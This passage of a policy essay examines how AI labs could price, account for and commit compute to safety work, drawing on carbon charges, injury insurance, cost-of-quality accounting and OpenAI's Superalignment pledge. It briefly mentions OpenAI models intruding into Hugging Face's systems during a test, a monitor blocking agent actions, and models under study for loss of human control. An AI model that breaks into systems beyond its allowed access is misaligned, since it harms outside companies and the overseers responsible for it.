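A report on energy use might have been enough to prompt such discoveries. Yale sent monthly progress reports to campus leaders and building managers. If managers of the uncharged buildings also received them, the difference between the charged and uncharged buildings measures the effect of adding a charge to that information. This comparison would be the closest available evidence on whether making a cost visible works as well as making someone pay it, and it would favour payment. But the researchers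 attributed the savings to greater awareness and competition between buildings as well as the higher price of energy, and the charge could have strengthened all three.

The trial split 20 buildings into four groups, so one unusually energetic manager could have changed a group's result. It also lasted only six months. Gillingham pointed to another limit when speaking to The New York Times, saying that on a campus "People are excited to try new things." Product managers with launch dates to meet may be less eager to try a new charging system.

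Yale then extended the charge to 259 buildings, which produce nearly 70% of its emissions. According to Yale Daily News, Yale pools all the money and returns it to the buildings based on how their energy use compares with past levels. Each building gains or loses money depending on whether it does better or worse than Yale as a whole. Esty summed up the pilot by saying that people work to reduce a harm when they have to pay for it.

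The example lab could copy this by charging $2.2m per risk point and returning the money in proportion to last year's scores. If the coding-agent team went from 70 points to 50 while the chat and API teams stayed at 10 and 20, the lab would collect $176m. The coding-agent team would pay $110m and get back $123.2m, a gain of $13.2m. The chat team would lose $4.4m and the API team $8.8m.

Under this scheme, shrinking the lab's safety group would not lower any team's charges, because they don't depend on that group's budget. This removes one of the main drawbacks of cost allocation. But like dividing the budget by risk, the scheme rewards teams only for improving relative to other teams. Safety flaws are also harder to measure than the energy use Yale metered, because two red-teamers can disagree about whether a flaw deserves one point or five.

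Many companies have adopted internal carbon prices, but there is little published evidence of the results. *Carbon Pricing Approaches for Climate Decisions in U.S. Higher Education* (Barron, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 600 businesses had an internal carbon price, but only 37 had disclosed that it actively changed their decisions. Others may have changed decisions without announcing it, since companies rarely publish such details.

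Many of these are proxy prices, which a company adds to a project's estimated cost when it compares options but which nobody pays. Princeton has used one for construction decisions since 2008, and Barron and colleagues list its latest price as $268 a ton. They report actual charges within businesses of $2 to $20 a ton, and proxy prices of $2 to $893. Managers may accept a high price more readily when it doesn't come out of their budgets.

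An AI lab could use a proxy price when it decides whether to launch a product. If an agent would bring in $50m of profit a year and the central safety group estimated $30m of expected harm to outsiders, the launch proposal would show a net benefit of $20m. The product team would lose no money, so it would have less reason to dispute the estimate. But once the lab approved the launch, the proxy price would give the team no further reason to make the agent safer.

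### Charging employers for injuries

Workplace injury insurance provides a larger body of evidence on charging for harm. Under experience rating, an employer with more injury claims than similar employers pays a higher premium, so the company where an injury happens pays part of its cost.

California's rating bureau, WCIRB, studied employers that had just become subject to experience rating, which ties an employer's premium to its own claims record. Three years after their first adjusted premium, the frequency of their claims had fallen by 17% relative to employers of similar size and industry that were not experience rated. A later review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reports that Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007), in *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms*, found moderate evidence that stronger experience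 rating reduces injuries. The later review found no clear evidence of its own, but it did not capture all the studies that the 2007 review used.

An employer can lower its premium by making the workplace safer, but it can also reduce claims without preventing injuries, by discouraging injured workers from claiming or by giving the dangerous jobs to a subcontractor. In a presentation on another review of this research, Mansfield (2012) asked whether some "unintended behaviours" would be less common without experience rating, and how experience rating affects temporary employment and subcontracting. A product team at an AI lab could similarly lower its safety charges by classifying an incident as a customer's misuse, or by leaving a risky feature to an outside developer who builds on the API.

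These studies compare whole companies, and a premium is money that leaves the company. But a charge between two teams is an entry in internal accounts, which matters to a manager only if bonuses, promotions or budgets depend on it. Serious AI incidents are also much rarer than workplace injuries. A product with a 2% chance of a disaster each year will probably go decades without one, and until then a lab that charges only for past incidents would charge its team nothing. The lab could also charge for near misses, such as a dangerous action that a monitor stopped, but the team might then report fewer of them.

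### The right price for a chip-hour

Opportunity cost matters most for compute. When customers are waiting for capacity, the example lab gives up about $2 in sales for each dollar of chip time it uses for something else, so the internal price of that time under Hirshleifer's rule is about $2.

The lab spends $220m on safety research and testing, including $90m on compute. At the higher price, that compute would appear as $180m and the total as $310m. The lab's whole research compute bill would rise from $2.7bn to $5.4bn, so safety would still be 3.3% of it. But a safety group with the same dollar budget could buy only half as many chip-hours. The model-training group would face the same increase, but it could probably make a stronger case for a larger budget because next year's sales depend on its work.

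If the price of compute moved with demand, as it did in Google Brain's old internal market, a large training run would also push up the price just as the safety group needed chips to examine the new model, so the group could afford less compute. The lab could prevent this by guaranteeing the group a set number of chip-hours, or by applying the *c* − *e* rule again and selling it compute at a discount that reflects the benefit to outsiders.

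A lab can charge such a price only if it records who uses its chips. Anthropic's share-offering documents, as quoted by Gan, describe its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The best-effort labels behind Anthropic's 6% estimate were enough for one published figure, but a team charged by the chip-hour would want more reliable records.

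The $2 price also applies only if safety work uses chips that would otherwise serve customers. If the chips would otherwise train more capable models, safety work delays the next model but doesn't reduce this quarter's sales.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Gan compares these two sources of safety compute in a mathematical model. The model leaves out money and counts the services that customers lose instead. Its hypothetical regulator divides one lab's compute to minimise the probability of catastrophe while limiting both lost services and delays to new capabilities. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

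The lab starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. With that split, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts, and its total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe over that period. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and is not an estimate from data.

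Compute has diminishing returns in all three uses. Doubling the compute for safety research from 5% to 10% raises the rate of safety learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute. Halving the compute for capability research delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

In the main case, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The value of those services rises with the square root of customers' compute, so their share of compute can fall from 45% to 35.2% (45% × 0.885²). Safety research then gets 14.8%.

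If the next percentage point comes from customers, they lose services immediately but nothing is delayed. Taking it from capability research instead makes the period end 0.11 months later, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives. The point then reduces danger by 25% more than one taken from customers, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once it has finished.

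The better source therefore depends on how many of those chips can serve customers afterwards. If all of them can, customers' share rises to 95%, delay is expensive, and the next point should come from customers. If none can, customers' share stays at 45%, and the next point should come from capability research. The two sources are equally good when customers' share ends up at 63.5%.

The model produces these probabilities, all within the same limit on lost services:

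| Policy in Gan's model | Safety's share of compute | Simulated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Original division | 5% | 75.0% |
| Constant share, all from customers | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Mostly early, all from customers | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |
| Constant share, all from capability research (no freed chips can serve customers) | 14.3% | 54.8% |
| Mostly early, from both (no freed chips can serve customers) | Varies | 50.1% |

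In these simulations, the amount and timing of safety compute matter more than its source. Early safety work helps most because it reduces all later danger and customers lose less when compute and models are at their weakest. If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, early work using compute taken from customers lowers it to about 14%. The threshold for choosing between the sources stays at 63.5%.

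Other assumptions move the threshold. If the limit on customers' loss of services is set at 34.5%, capability research is the cheaper source whatever happens to the freed chips, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last. The same is true at the original limit if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. If it starts with less than 42%, customers are the cheaper source even if none of the freed chips can serve them. The result also depends heavily on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers, which is assumed rather than measured.

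Gan applies the 64% threshold to Anthropic. At least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with at least 62% in 2025. The 2026 share would favour taking extra safety compute from capability research, but it includes free users and internal use, so capability research alone may have been below the threshold.

The model covers a single lab, represents its rivals only by a 12-month limit on delay, and gives the lab no profits or aims of its own, so it cannot be used to predict what managers would do if they saw a price for compute. Anthropic has said that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity and that it prioritises frontier research. Gan takes this to suggest that its managers already value a chip-hour of research above the revenue from selling it to customers. Part of that value comes from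 staying ahead of competitors. If Anthropic charged its safety teams that much per chip-hour, safety compute would cost them more than the lost sales, and the price would leave out the danger that faster capability research creates for everyone else.

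## Recording the harm that safety work prevents

Suppose evaluators at the example lab find that a new model can break into a bank's computers, and developers fix it before release. The lab's accounts will show the evaluators' salaries and the chips they used, but nothing for the break-in that the fix prevented, because accountants record transactions and a prevented incident doesn't produce one.

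Labs' public reports have a similar gap. Delaware law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the company's disclosures describe "effort rather than results".

### The cost-of-quality model

Manufacturers have the same difficulty with quality control, since the wages of inspectors appear in the accounts and the defects they prevent do not. The cost-of-quality model puts spending on quality next to the cost of failures. IISE's *Measuring the cost of quality* quotes a definition from the American Society for Quality, which counts any cost that a company would have avoided if quality were perfect. The usual version of the model has four categories, and an AI lab could fill them in like this:

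| Category | In a factory | In an AI lab | Example lab ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Better design, staff training | Alignment research | 120 |
| Inspection | Testing parts and products | Evaluations, red-teaming, running safeguard classifiers | 180 |
| Internal failure | Scrap and repairs before sale | Retraining a model that fails an evaluation | 90 |
| External failure | Returns, warranty claims, lawsuits | Investigating incidents, refunds, legal claims | 50 |

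The two failure amounts are assumptions. The lab already pays them under other headings, so collecting them in one report would not change its profit.

Managers use the report to compare the first two rows with the last two. If another $10m of red-teaming lowers failure costs by $15m, it pays for itself. But a better red team finds more faults, so the lab's internal failure costs may rise at first, and a finance chief could mistake the increase for worse performance.

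The categories also work only if a product can't hurt outsiders before the company sells it. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before any customer had used them. OpenAI could record its clean-up as an internal failure because it had not released the models, or as an external failure because the intrusion hit another company.

### What happened at companies that reported quality costs

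Ittner's *Exploratory Evidence on the Behavior of Quality Costs* (1996) tracked the quality costs that 49 manufacturing units of 21 companies reported over time. Most units steadily reduced their failure costs while holding prevention and inspection spending level or cutting it. These results fit the theory that a company with an effective quality programme learns from each fault and needs little or no extra spending to keep improving. An older theory held instead that a company must keep spending more on prevention to have fewer defects.

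That finding could support opposite decisions at an AI lab. A head of safety could use falling failure costs to show that the $300m was achieving something, which the lab's ordinary accounts don't show. A finance chief could use the same trend to propose freezing or cutting the $300m. Ittner's factories could safely freeze or cut their prevention spending if they kept making similar products, because last year's lessons still applied. But a lab replaces its models every few months with more capable ones, which can fail in new ways.

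*A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices* (Schiffauerova and Thomson, 2006) found that companies that adopt cost of quality methods reduce their quality costs and improve quality for their customers, but that most quality programmes do not use these methods, despite academic interest. Companies that measure quality costs probably care more about quality to begin with, so the review is better evidence that cost reports can accompany improvement than that they cause it. Ittner's study has the same limit because all 49 units reported their costs, so there was no comparison group of similar factories that did not.

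Larger companies may also need to spend less on quality relative to their sales. Using more than 400 observations, Sturm, Kaiser and Hartmann (2019) found in *Long-run dynamics between cost of quality and quality performance* that quality costs grew less than half as fast as sales volume. If safety costs behaved this way, a 50% rise in the example lab's sales would raise its safety spending from $300m to less than $375m. Safety spending would then fall from 3% of revenue to under 2.5%, even though no one had cut it.

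This works best for frequent failures. A factory that ships a million parts will learn within weeks whether a new inspection method works. But an AI lab with a 2% chance of a serious incident each year will record no external failure costs from such incidents in about 98 years out of 100.

### Hidden costs in steel and oil

Companies already record some costs of safety and of accidents, but under headings that don't show what caused them. *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation* (Joshi, Krishnan and Lave, 2001) used data from 55 US steel mills to estimate how much of the cost of environmental rules was recorded outside the environmental accounts. Mills recorded the cost of running pollution-control equipment as environmental. But many also responded to the rules by buying iron-ore pellets or burning natural gas instead of coal, and recorded the extra expense under materials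 or energy.

*Do Traditional Accounting Systems "Hide" Costs?* (Joshi and Krishnan, 2014) estimates hidden environmental costs indirectly, from how a steel mill's total cost varied with its output, the prices it paid, technical progress and its reported environmental costs. If the accounts captured every environmental cost, total cost would rise by $1 with each additional $1 reported. The paper estimates the increase at $9.23 at mills that make steel from ore and $10.68 at those that melt scrap. At the ore mills, the $8.23 that the environmental accounts missed consisted of $3.33 in labour, $3.01 in materials, $0.95 in energy and $0.94 in capital.

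Mills that spend more on pollution control may cost more to run for other reasons, and the estimate would be too high if the model missed those reasons. The ratio also varies between industries. Joshi and Krishnan cite a study of food-safety rules in the seafood industry that found only $1.10 of unreported cost for each reported dollar.

These are hidden costs of *preventing* harm. If the example lab looked for the equivalent, it might find slower responses because of classifiers, launches that waited for evaluations, and engineers' time spent fixing flaws. Adding these to the safety total would make safety work look more expensive. Steel companies were complaining about the cost of regulation, so they had a reason to publish such a figure, but they mostly hadn't calculated it. Joshi and Krishnan suggest managers may not have known how large the hidden part was, or may have thought it didn't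 matter as long as the total cost of steel was right.

The oil company Amoco and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent two years studying pollution at Amoco's refinery in Yorktown, Virginia. *Amoco-US Environmental Protection Agency, pollution prevention project, Yorktown, Virginia* (1992) reports that the refinery could meet current and expected environmental requirements for 20–25% of what the mandated methods cost. The saving comes from meeting the same requirements more cheaply, so it doesn't show that Amoco would have profited from reducing pollution voluntarily. Boyd (1998), in *Searching for the Profit in Pollution Prevention*, cites a 1992 EPA study of a large refinery, apparently Yorktown, in which most of the options for reducing pollution would have lost money. Only one was expected to earn a better return than the refinery's projects had historically earned.

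### The cost of accidents

Accident-cost accounting measures the harm itself. In the 1920s Herbert Heinrich estimated that insurance covered only about a quarter of what an average workplace accident cost an American company. The company bore the rest through colleagues' lost time, disrupted production and hiring replacements, and its managers rarely saw those costs together.

Later studies found very different proportions, partly because they defined "hidden" differently. Heinrich meant costs that insurance did not cover. Rikhardsson and Impgaard, in *Corporate cost of occupational accidents* (2004), tested a method in nine Danish companies that counts a cost as hidden if managers cannot trace it to the accident in the company's accounting system. Rikhardsson (2005), in *Accounting for Health and Safety costs*, reports an average hidden share of 35%, with a range of 2% to 98% depending on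 the accident. A 35% hidden share makes the full cost about one and a half times the visible cost, compared with four times at Heinrich's 75%. Because the share varies so much, an AI lab could not use a standard multiplier and would have to trace the costs of its own incidents.

Poor records can also make accidents look less costly than they are. Rikhardsson describes studies in the Nordic furniture industry that found much lower accident costs at companies that had trouble producing the data. If the example lab's engineers spent 2,000 hours dealing with a dangerous flaw in the coding agent but recorded the time as ordinary maintenance, the lab would have no record of the flaw's cost.

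### What companies did with the figures

Showing managers these costs is supposed to change what they do, but few researchers have checked whether it does. Rikhardsson writes that the effect on managers' decisions is "by no means certain" and leaves the study of changes in company practice to future research.

The British study *Perceptions of the cost implications of health and safety failures* (Haefeli, Haslam and Haslam, 2005) comes closest to a test. The researchers interviewed 283 managers, safety staff and workers' representatives at 129 organisations, about a quarter of which had tried to measure the cost of accidents. They then gave 40 organisations a method for recording those costs as accidents happened, for 4 to 16 weeks. The organisations recorded 795 accidents, which cost £195 on average and ranged from £3 to £20,859.

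In follow-up interviews a month or two later, most participants thought the figures were accurate and about what they had expected. Most had used them in a safety report or training session, or planned to, but most had not begun to measure accident costs regularly or changed how they measured them. Haefeli and colleagues did not measure safety spending or follow a comparison group, so the study mainly shows that the figures had little effect on record-keeping. The low average of £195 per accident may be one reason, since it gives managers little cause for alarm. It covered only immediate costs, not later absences or legal claims.

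Case studies from environmental accounting are more encouraging. In *The Green Bottom Line*, Bennett and James describe how AT&T used to divide the cost of lead soldering among products by the cost of their materials, so a product soldered once could be charged as much as one soldered ten times. AT&T's accountants changed the system to reflect the number of soldering operations, which gave designers a reason to reduce them. But the new system also changed each product's charge, so the case doesn't show that information alone would have been enough.

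*Green Ledgers*, a set of case studies from the World Resources Institute, covers nine companies. DuPont found that environmental costs made up more than 19% of the cost of manufacturing one pesticide. Cascade Cabinet, a furniture maker, cut its manufacturing costs significantly by switching from a hazardous lacquer to a safer varnish. Such changes saved the companies money, so managers had reason to make them even if they didn't care about outsiders. A lab can expect a cost report to give its managers the same reason to invest in safety work that saves the lab money, for example by catching a flaw that would otherwise force an expensive retraining.

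Boyd, by contrast, studied three pollution-prevention projects that had stalled or disappointed, at Dow, Monsanto and DuPont. Technical problems, weak markets and regulatory barriers held them back, and Boyd found no sign that managers had failed to appreciate the financial benefits. But Boyd chose only projects that the companies had already analysed financially, so the sample could not include opportunities that nobody noticed because their benefits were hidden.

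Rikhardsson offers four questions, drawn from earlier research, for predicting whether accident costs will affect decisions:

- Are the costs large compared with others that the company or department faces?
- Can managers change them?
- Do the benefits arrive soon enough for managers to see them?
- Do managers have information about what their actions achieved?

A lab could answer yes to all four questions for frequent problems, such as a coding agent that deletes customers' files. A catastrophe that may not happen for decades would do enormous harm, but managers would probably never see a benefit from preventing it or learn whether their precautions had worked.

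### Own loss and outside loss

The example lab spends $60m a year on evaluations, which we assume cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would cost the lab $3bn in repairs, legal claims and lost customers (its own loss). It would also cause $20bn of harm to others that the lab doesn't pay for (the outside loss).

The programme removes one percentage point of risk, so the lab expects to save 1% of $3bn, or $30m a year. Since the programme costs $60m, the lab has a financial interest in cutting it. But outsiders expect to save $200m, which brings the total saving to $230m, almost four times the cost.

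In general, if a programme costs *C* and lowers the chance of an incident that would cost the lab *L* and everyone else *X* by *d*, the lab profits when *dL* is greater than *C*. The lab and everyone else gain overall when *d*(*L* + *X*) is greater than *C*. The programme therefore has to lower the yearly chance of an incident by at least 2 percentage points to pay for itself, but by only 0.26 points to be worthwhile overall.

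The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If evaluations always halve the chance, the sums come out like this:

| Yearly chance without and with evaluations | Saving to the lab ($m) | Saving to everyone ($m) | Chance of ten years without an incident if the lab did no evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 3 | 23 | 98% |
| 0.6% and 0.3% | 9 | 69 | 94% |
| 2% and 1% | 30 | 230 | 82% |
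| 4% and 2% | 60 | 460 | 66% |
| 10% and 5% | 150 | 1,150 | 35% |

At the lowest estimate, the $60m programme costs more than it saves, even when the lab counts everyone's losses, and at the highest it saves the lab more than twice its cost. Ten years without an incident would not show which estimate is right, because such a run is likely if the chance is 0.2% and still quite possible if it is 10%. Estimates of how well evaluations work are just as uncertain. If evaluations cut the chance only from 2% to 1.8%, the saving to everyone falls to $46m, which is less than the programme costs.

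The lab's own loss is also uncertain. A $3bn loss is ten times the lab's yearly profit and could bankrupt it. Its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so if it were worth only $1bn, their expected saving would fall to $10m. But managers who badly want the company to survive would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as households do when they buy fire insurance.

Anthropic's share-offering prospectus is a public example of a lab counting only its own losses. According to Chakravorti, it spends about 30% of its 240,000 words on risk, including rogue agents, job losses and catastrophe, but treats each as a possible cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering the costs to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising in a document for investors, but a lab that bases its safety budget on the same list of costs would leave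 out $200m of the $230m.

### Should a lab put the benefit in money?

Bennett and James argue that financial figures attract managers' attention more quickly than other information, and that proposals are more likely to succeed if the company can assess them like any other investment. They cite the manufacturer 3M, which adds up the first-year savings from its pollution-prevention projects, and the medical company Baxter, which publishes an annual statement of environmental expenses and savings. A safety group with a similar statement could show it to executives who are looking for cuts to reach a profit target.

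3M can measure savings by comparing its waste bills before and after a project, but a lab would have to calculate most of its savings from incidents that did not happen. For example, Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or at least 21,000 in total. If one in 1,000 of the blocked actions would have done $1m of damage each, the monitor prevented about $21m of harm. If one in 100 would have, it prevented over $210m. The count of blocked actions is reliable, but the tenfold difference between these estimates comes from a guess about how many of those actions would have caused damage.

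A poor estimate can do more damage than no estimate. Without an estimate, the example lab's executives might keep the evaluations because they think releasing an untested model would be reckless. Once a report shows a $30m saving next to a $60m cost, a finance chief has a documented reason to cut them. If the report included the $20bn outside loss, the saving would exceed the cost, but a sceptic could dismiss that figure as one the safety group made up to protect its budget. The group does have an interest in a high estimate, as product managers do in a low one.

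The lab could instead report the break-even point and ask whether evaluations plausibly lower the yearly chance of an incident by at least 0.26 percentage points. People who disagree about whether the true figure is 1 point or 3 can still agree that it is above 0.26. This comparison does not help when the plausible range includes the break-even point. Executives would also still have to decide whether to count outsiders' losses, but they would have to do so openly instead of leaving the decision to whoever chose which losses to include.

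Reports on frequent failures need fewer assumptions. The lab could record how many dangerous flaws its testers found before release, how many its customers found afterwards, and what each flaw cost to fix. If testers found 90 flaws this year and customers found 10, testing caught 90% of the known flaws. That would be useful evidence about the testers' work, but it wouldn't account for flaws that neither group found or show how much the flaws affect the risk of a catastrophe.

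### Whether customers or courts close the gap

Safety work could also make up the $30m shortfall by winning customers. The example lab spends half its revenue on serving customers, so it would need about $60m of extra sales, or 0.6% of its revenue, to earn another $30m. That seems achievable if a few large companies choose the lab because they trust its models. The sales would have to be new business, because the lab's own $3bn loss already includes customers who would leave after an incident.

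The evidence from other industries is mixed. WRI reports that when Dow had to choose between closing a product line and investing in cleaner technology, its industrial customers accepted slightly higher prices. They wanted a guaranteed supply in return, so they may have cared little about the pollution. Boyd reports relatively weak demand for DuCare, a DuPont product that helped other businesses prevent pollution. Lenders may reward caution more reliably. Bennett and James report that the engineering group Kvaerner paid slightly lower interest because of its good environmental record. If the example lab owed $10bn, a rate 0.3 percentage points lower would save it $30m a year.

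Some safety work also loses customers. If rule-breakers again bring in 5% of the example lab's revenue, banning them all would cut sales by $500m and profit by $250m, because the lab would save the cost of serving them. A lab that added up the commercial benefits of safety work would have to subtract that loss, and the result might not favour safety work.

The other reply is that safety work lowers a lab's legal liability, but it does so only to the extent that the lab would have to pay for the harm. The example lab bears $3bn of a $23bn loss, or 13%. If courts made it pay another $3bn to the people it harmed, its expected saving from the evaluations would rise to $60m and they would break even.

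The evidence for this argument is better than for the one about customers. Managers told Haefeli and colleagues that liability claims, insurance premiums, legal exposure and reputation influenced safety more than the cost of accidents did. They also listed clients' expectations. Caskey and Ozel's findings on insurance costs and government contracts support the argument too. Figures on whether customers, insurers or courts make AI labs pay for poor safety are hard to find.

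Liability could also discourage labs from keeping these records. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". An internal report that estimated a 2% yearly chance of $20bn in harm to outsiders would be even more useful to someone suing the lab, especially if the lab had then cut its evaluations. The lab's lawyers might advise the safety group not to write the estimate down.

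## Committing to a fixed share, and relabelling work to meet it

A lab that can't say what its safety work will save can still promise to spend a fixed share of its resources on it. Anthropic has reported a share but not committed to one. It estimated that safety took 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. If next year's figure is 3%, Anthropic will need to explain the drop, but it won't have broken a promise. A lab that had committed to 6% would have to find more compute for safety, do less of its other research, or change what it counts as safety work.

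A commitment could protect safety work in a bad quarter. If the example lab cuts its safety spending from $300m to $200m, the safety share of all spending falls from 3.1% to 2.1%. Without a commitment, the finance chief needs only the chief executive's agreement to make that cut. If the lab has publicly promised 3%, somebody also has to defend the breach to customers, staff and regulators. Gan found that a lab usually loses little by fixing a share early. But a commitment gives the lab much more reason to inflate its safety share than reporting alone does.

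### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised that over four years it would put 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" into the problem. Because the promise did not cover compute that OpenAI secured later, it was for a fixed quantity, which would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips.

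The schedule was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute a year when it makes such a pledge, and its supply then doubles every year. Safety's share of each year's compute would be:

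| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

On the last reading, nobody could show that the lab had broken its promise until the four years were over.

Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget. Managers reassessed that budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more compute in between. Jan Leike, who led the team with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

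Most of Kahn's sources said the trouble grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the influence to argue for the team's share. One said it had been there from the start. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware.

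The pledge was about as visible as a safety budget can be, but it apparently had little effect on the quarterly budget. But it is a poor test of what a well-drafted commitment could do, because OpenAI set no yearly minimum or method of measurement. Sutskever's role also suggests that the team's compute depended more on a powerful advocate than on the published number.

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman that July to ask whether OpenAI would honour its 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage safety research was getting. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise over multiple years, as NDTV reported, but gave no current percentage. Altman then wrote that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

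Altman's wording covers more work than the original did. OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it can fairly argue that it never promised all the compute to one team. But the promise was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI said its work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, was in addition to that. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include this additional work, which would bring OpenAI closer to 20% without any change in how it allocates compute.

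The four-year pledge ends in July 2027, and it is hard to find a public account of how much compute OpenAI has counted towards it. Under the pledge's broad wording, OpenAI could even count the monitoring system it announced in August 2026, though that system's 20% overhead is otherwise unrelated to the pledge. According to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company that counts safety-adjacent projects could meet almost any target.

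### Proposals for minimum shares

Other people have proposed shares that every lab would have to meet. In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They argued that safety had fallen far behind, citing an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about it. That is a good reason to want more than 3%, but it doesn't justify a third in particular. "Ethical use" is also broad enough to include a good deal of ordinary product work.

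A third of the example lab's $4bn research budget would be $1.33bn, six times the $220m it spends on safety research and testing. The extra $1.1bn is nearly four times its operating profit, so most of the money would have to come from other research.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government set minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety work, for example 70% and 25%. The minimums are mainly meant to slow the development of more capable models. If the example lab spends $7bn a year on compute, including $2.7bn for research, it would have to raise safety compute from $90m to $1.75bn and would have only $350m left for other research.

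Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check that the lab published all the code and results from the 25% of compute, with limited exceptions, rather than decide which work is safety work. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors, and outsiders could spot flagrant violations. The government would also measure how quickly models were improving and adjust the minimums.

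Publication is a cleverer test than a definition, but it has drawbacks. A lab shouldn't publish a working method for breaking into a bank, but it could use any exception for dangerous findings to withhold other work it would rather keep secret. It could also satisfy the rule by publishing useless safety research. Lifland and colleagues say they spent less than a week on their ideas and would ultimately prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

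The most recent proposal makes the share depend on how capable models are. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks labs to commit 25% of compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The share would then keep rising. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20–30% of a plant's capital cost, at the lower bound. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700bn and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6bn. ptd also assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. If *D* is the damage from the hack in billions of dollars, an AI attack as costly as Chernobyl becomes possible at a score of about

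169 + 5 × log₂(700 / *D*)

That gives 208 if *D* is 3 and 203 if it is 6. The score depends far more on the assumption that danger doubles every five points than on the size of the hack. If danger doubled every ten points, the score would be about 240, and if it doubled every three, it would be about 190. ptd took the five points from an old relationship between the index and the length of tasks that models can finish, and calls the step from task length to danger heavily simplified and inaccurate.

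The nuclear comparison has a different problem, because regulators don't require plants to spend a set share on safety. They require equipment such as backup cooling and a containment building, and 20–30% is what that equipment happens to cost. ptd argues for the proposal mostly on political grounds, saying that 25% is obviously not enough, but that labs might accept it and it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

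Dean and Larsen would cap capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. A lab could meet the cap by serving more customers, so it would have no need to relabel product work as safety, though it would still have an incentive to relabel capabilities research.

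Any such rule also has to avoid discouraging safety work. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) consider laws that apply only to models or developers above a certain cost or amount of compute. They want accounting standards that are hard to game and do not discourage labs from reducing risk. These aims can conflict, because counting safety compute towards the threshold gives labs a reason to do less safety work, while exempting it gives them a reason to label other work as safety.

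### Why rewarding one measure can reduce other work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort between two tasks. Let *t*₁ be the effort on a task whose results the employer can measure well, and *t*₂ the effort on one whose results it can barely measure. The worker's dislike of overwork depends only on total effort, *t*₁ + *t*₂.

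A worker on a fixed salary still does a reasonable amount of work, because people don't mind some effort. The worker also has no reason to prefer either task, so they will divide their time however the employer asks.

Now the employer adds a bonus of *a*₁ for each unit of measured results. Moving an hour from the second task to the first earns the worker *a*₁ and requires no extra effort, so the worker moves every hour. Suppose a safety researcher used to spend 20 hours a week running experiments and 20 hours interpreting the results, and a bonus now rewards experiments. The researcher might work 44 hours instead of 40, but will spend all of them running experiments, so nobody will interpret the results.

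The employer could offer an equal bonus, *a*₂ = *a*₁, for the second task. But if its results are hard to measure, that bonus depends largely on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want higher pay in return. In the model this extra pay is

½*r*(*a*₁²σ₁² + *a*₂²σ₂²)

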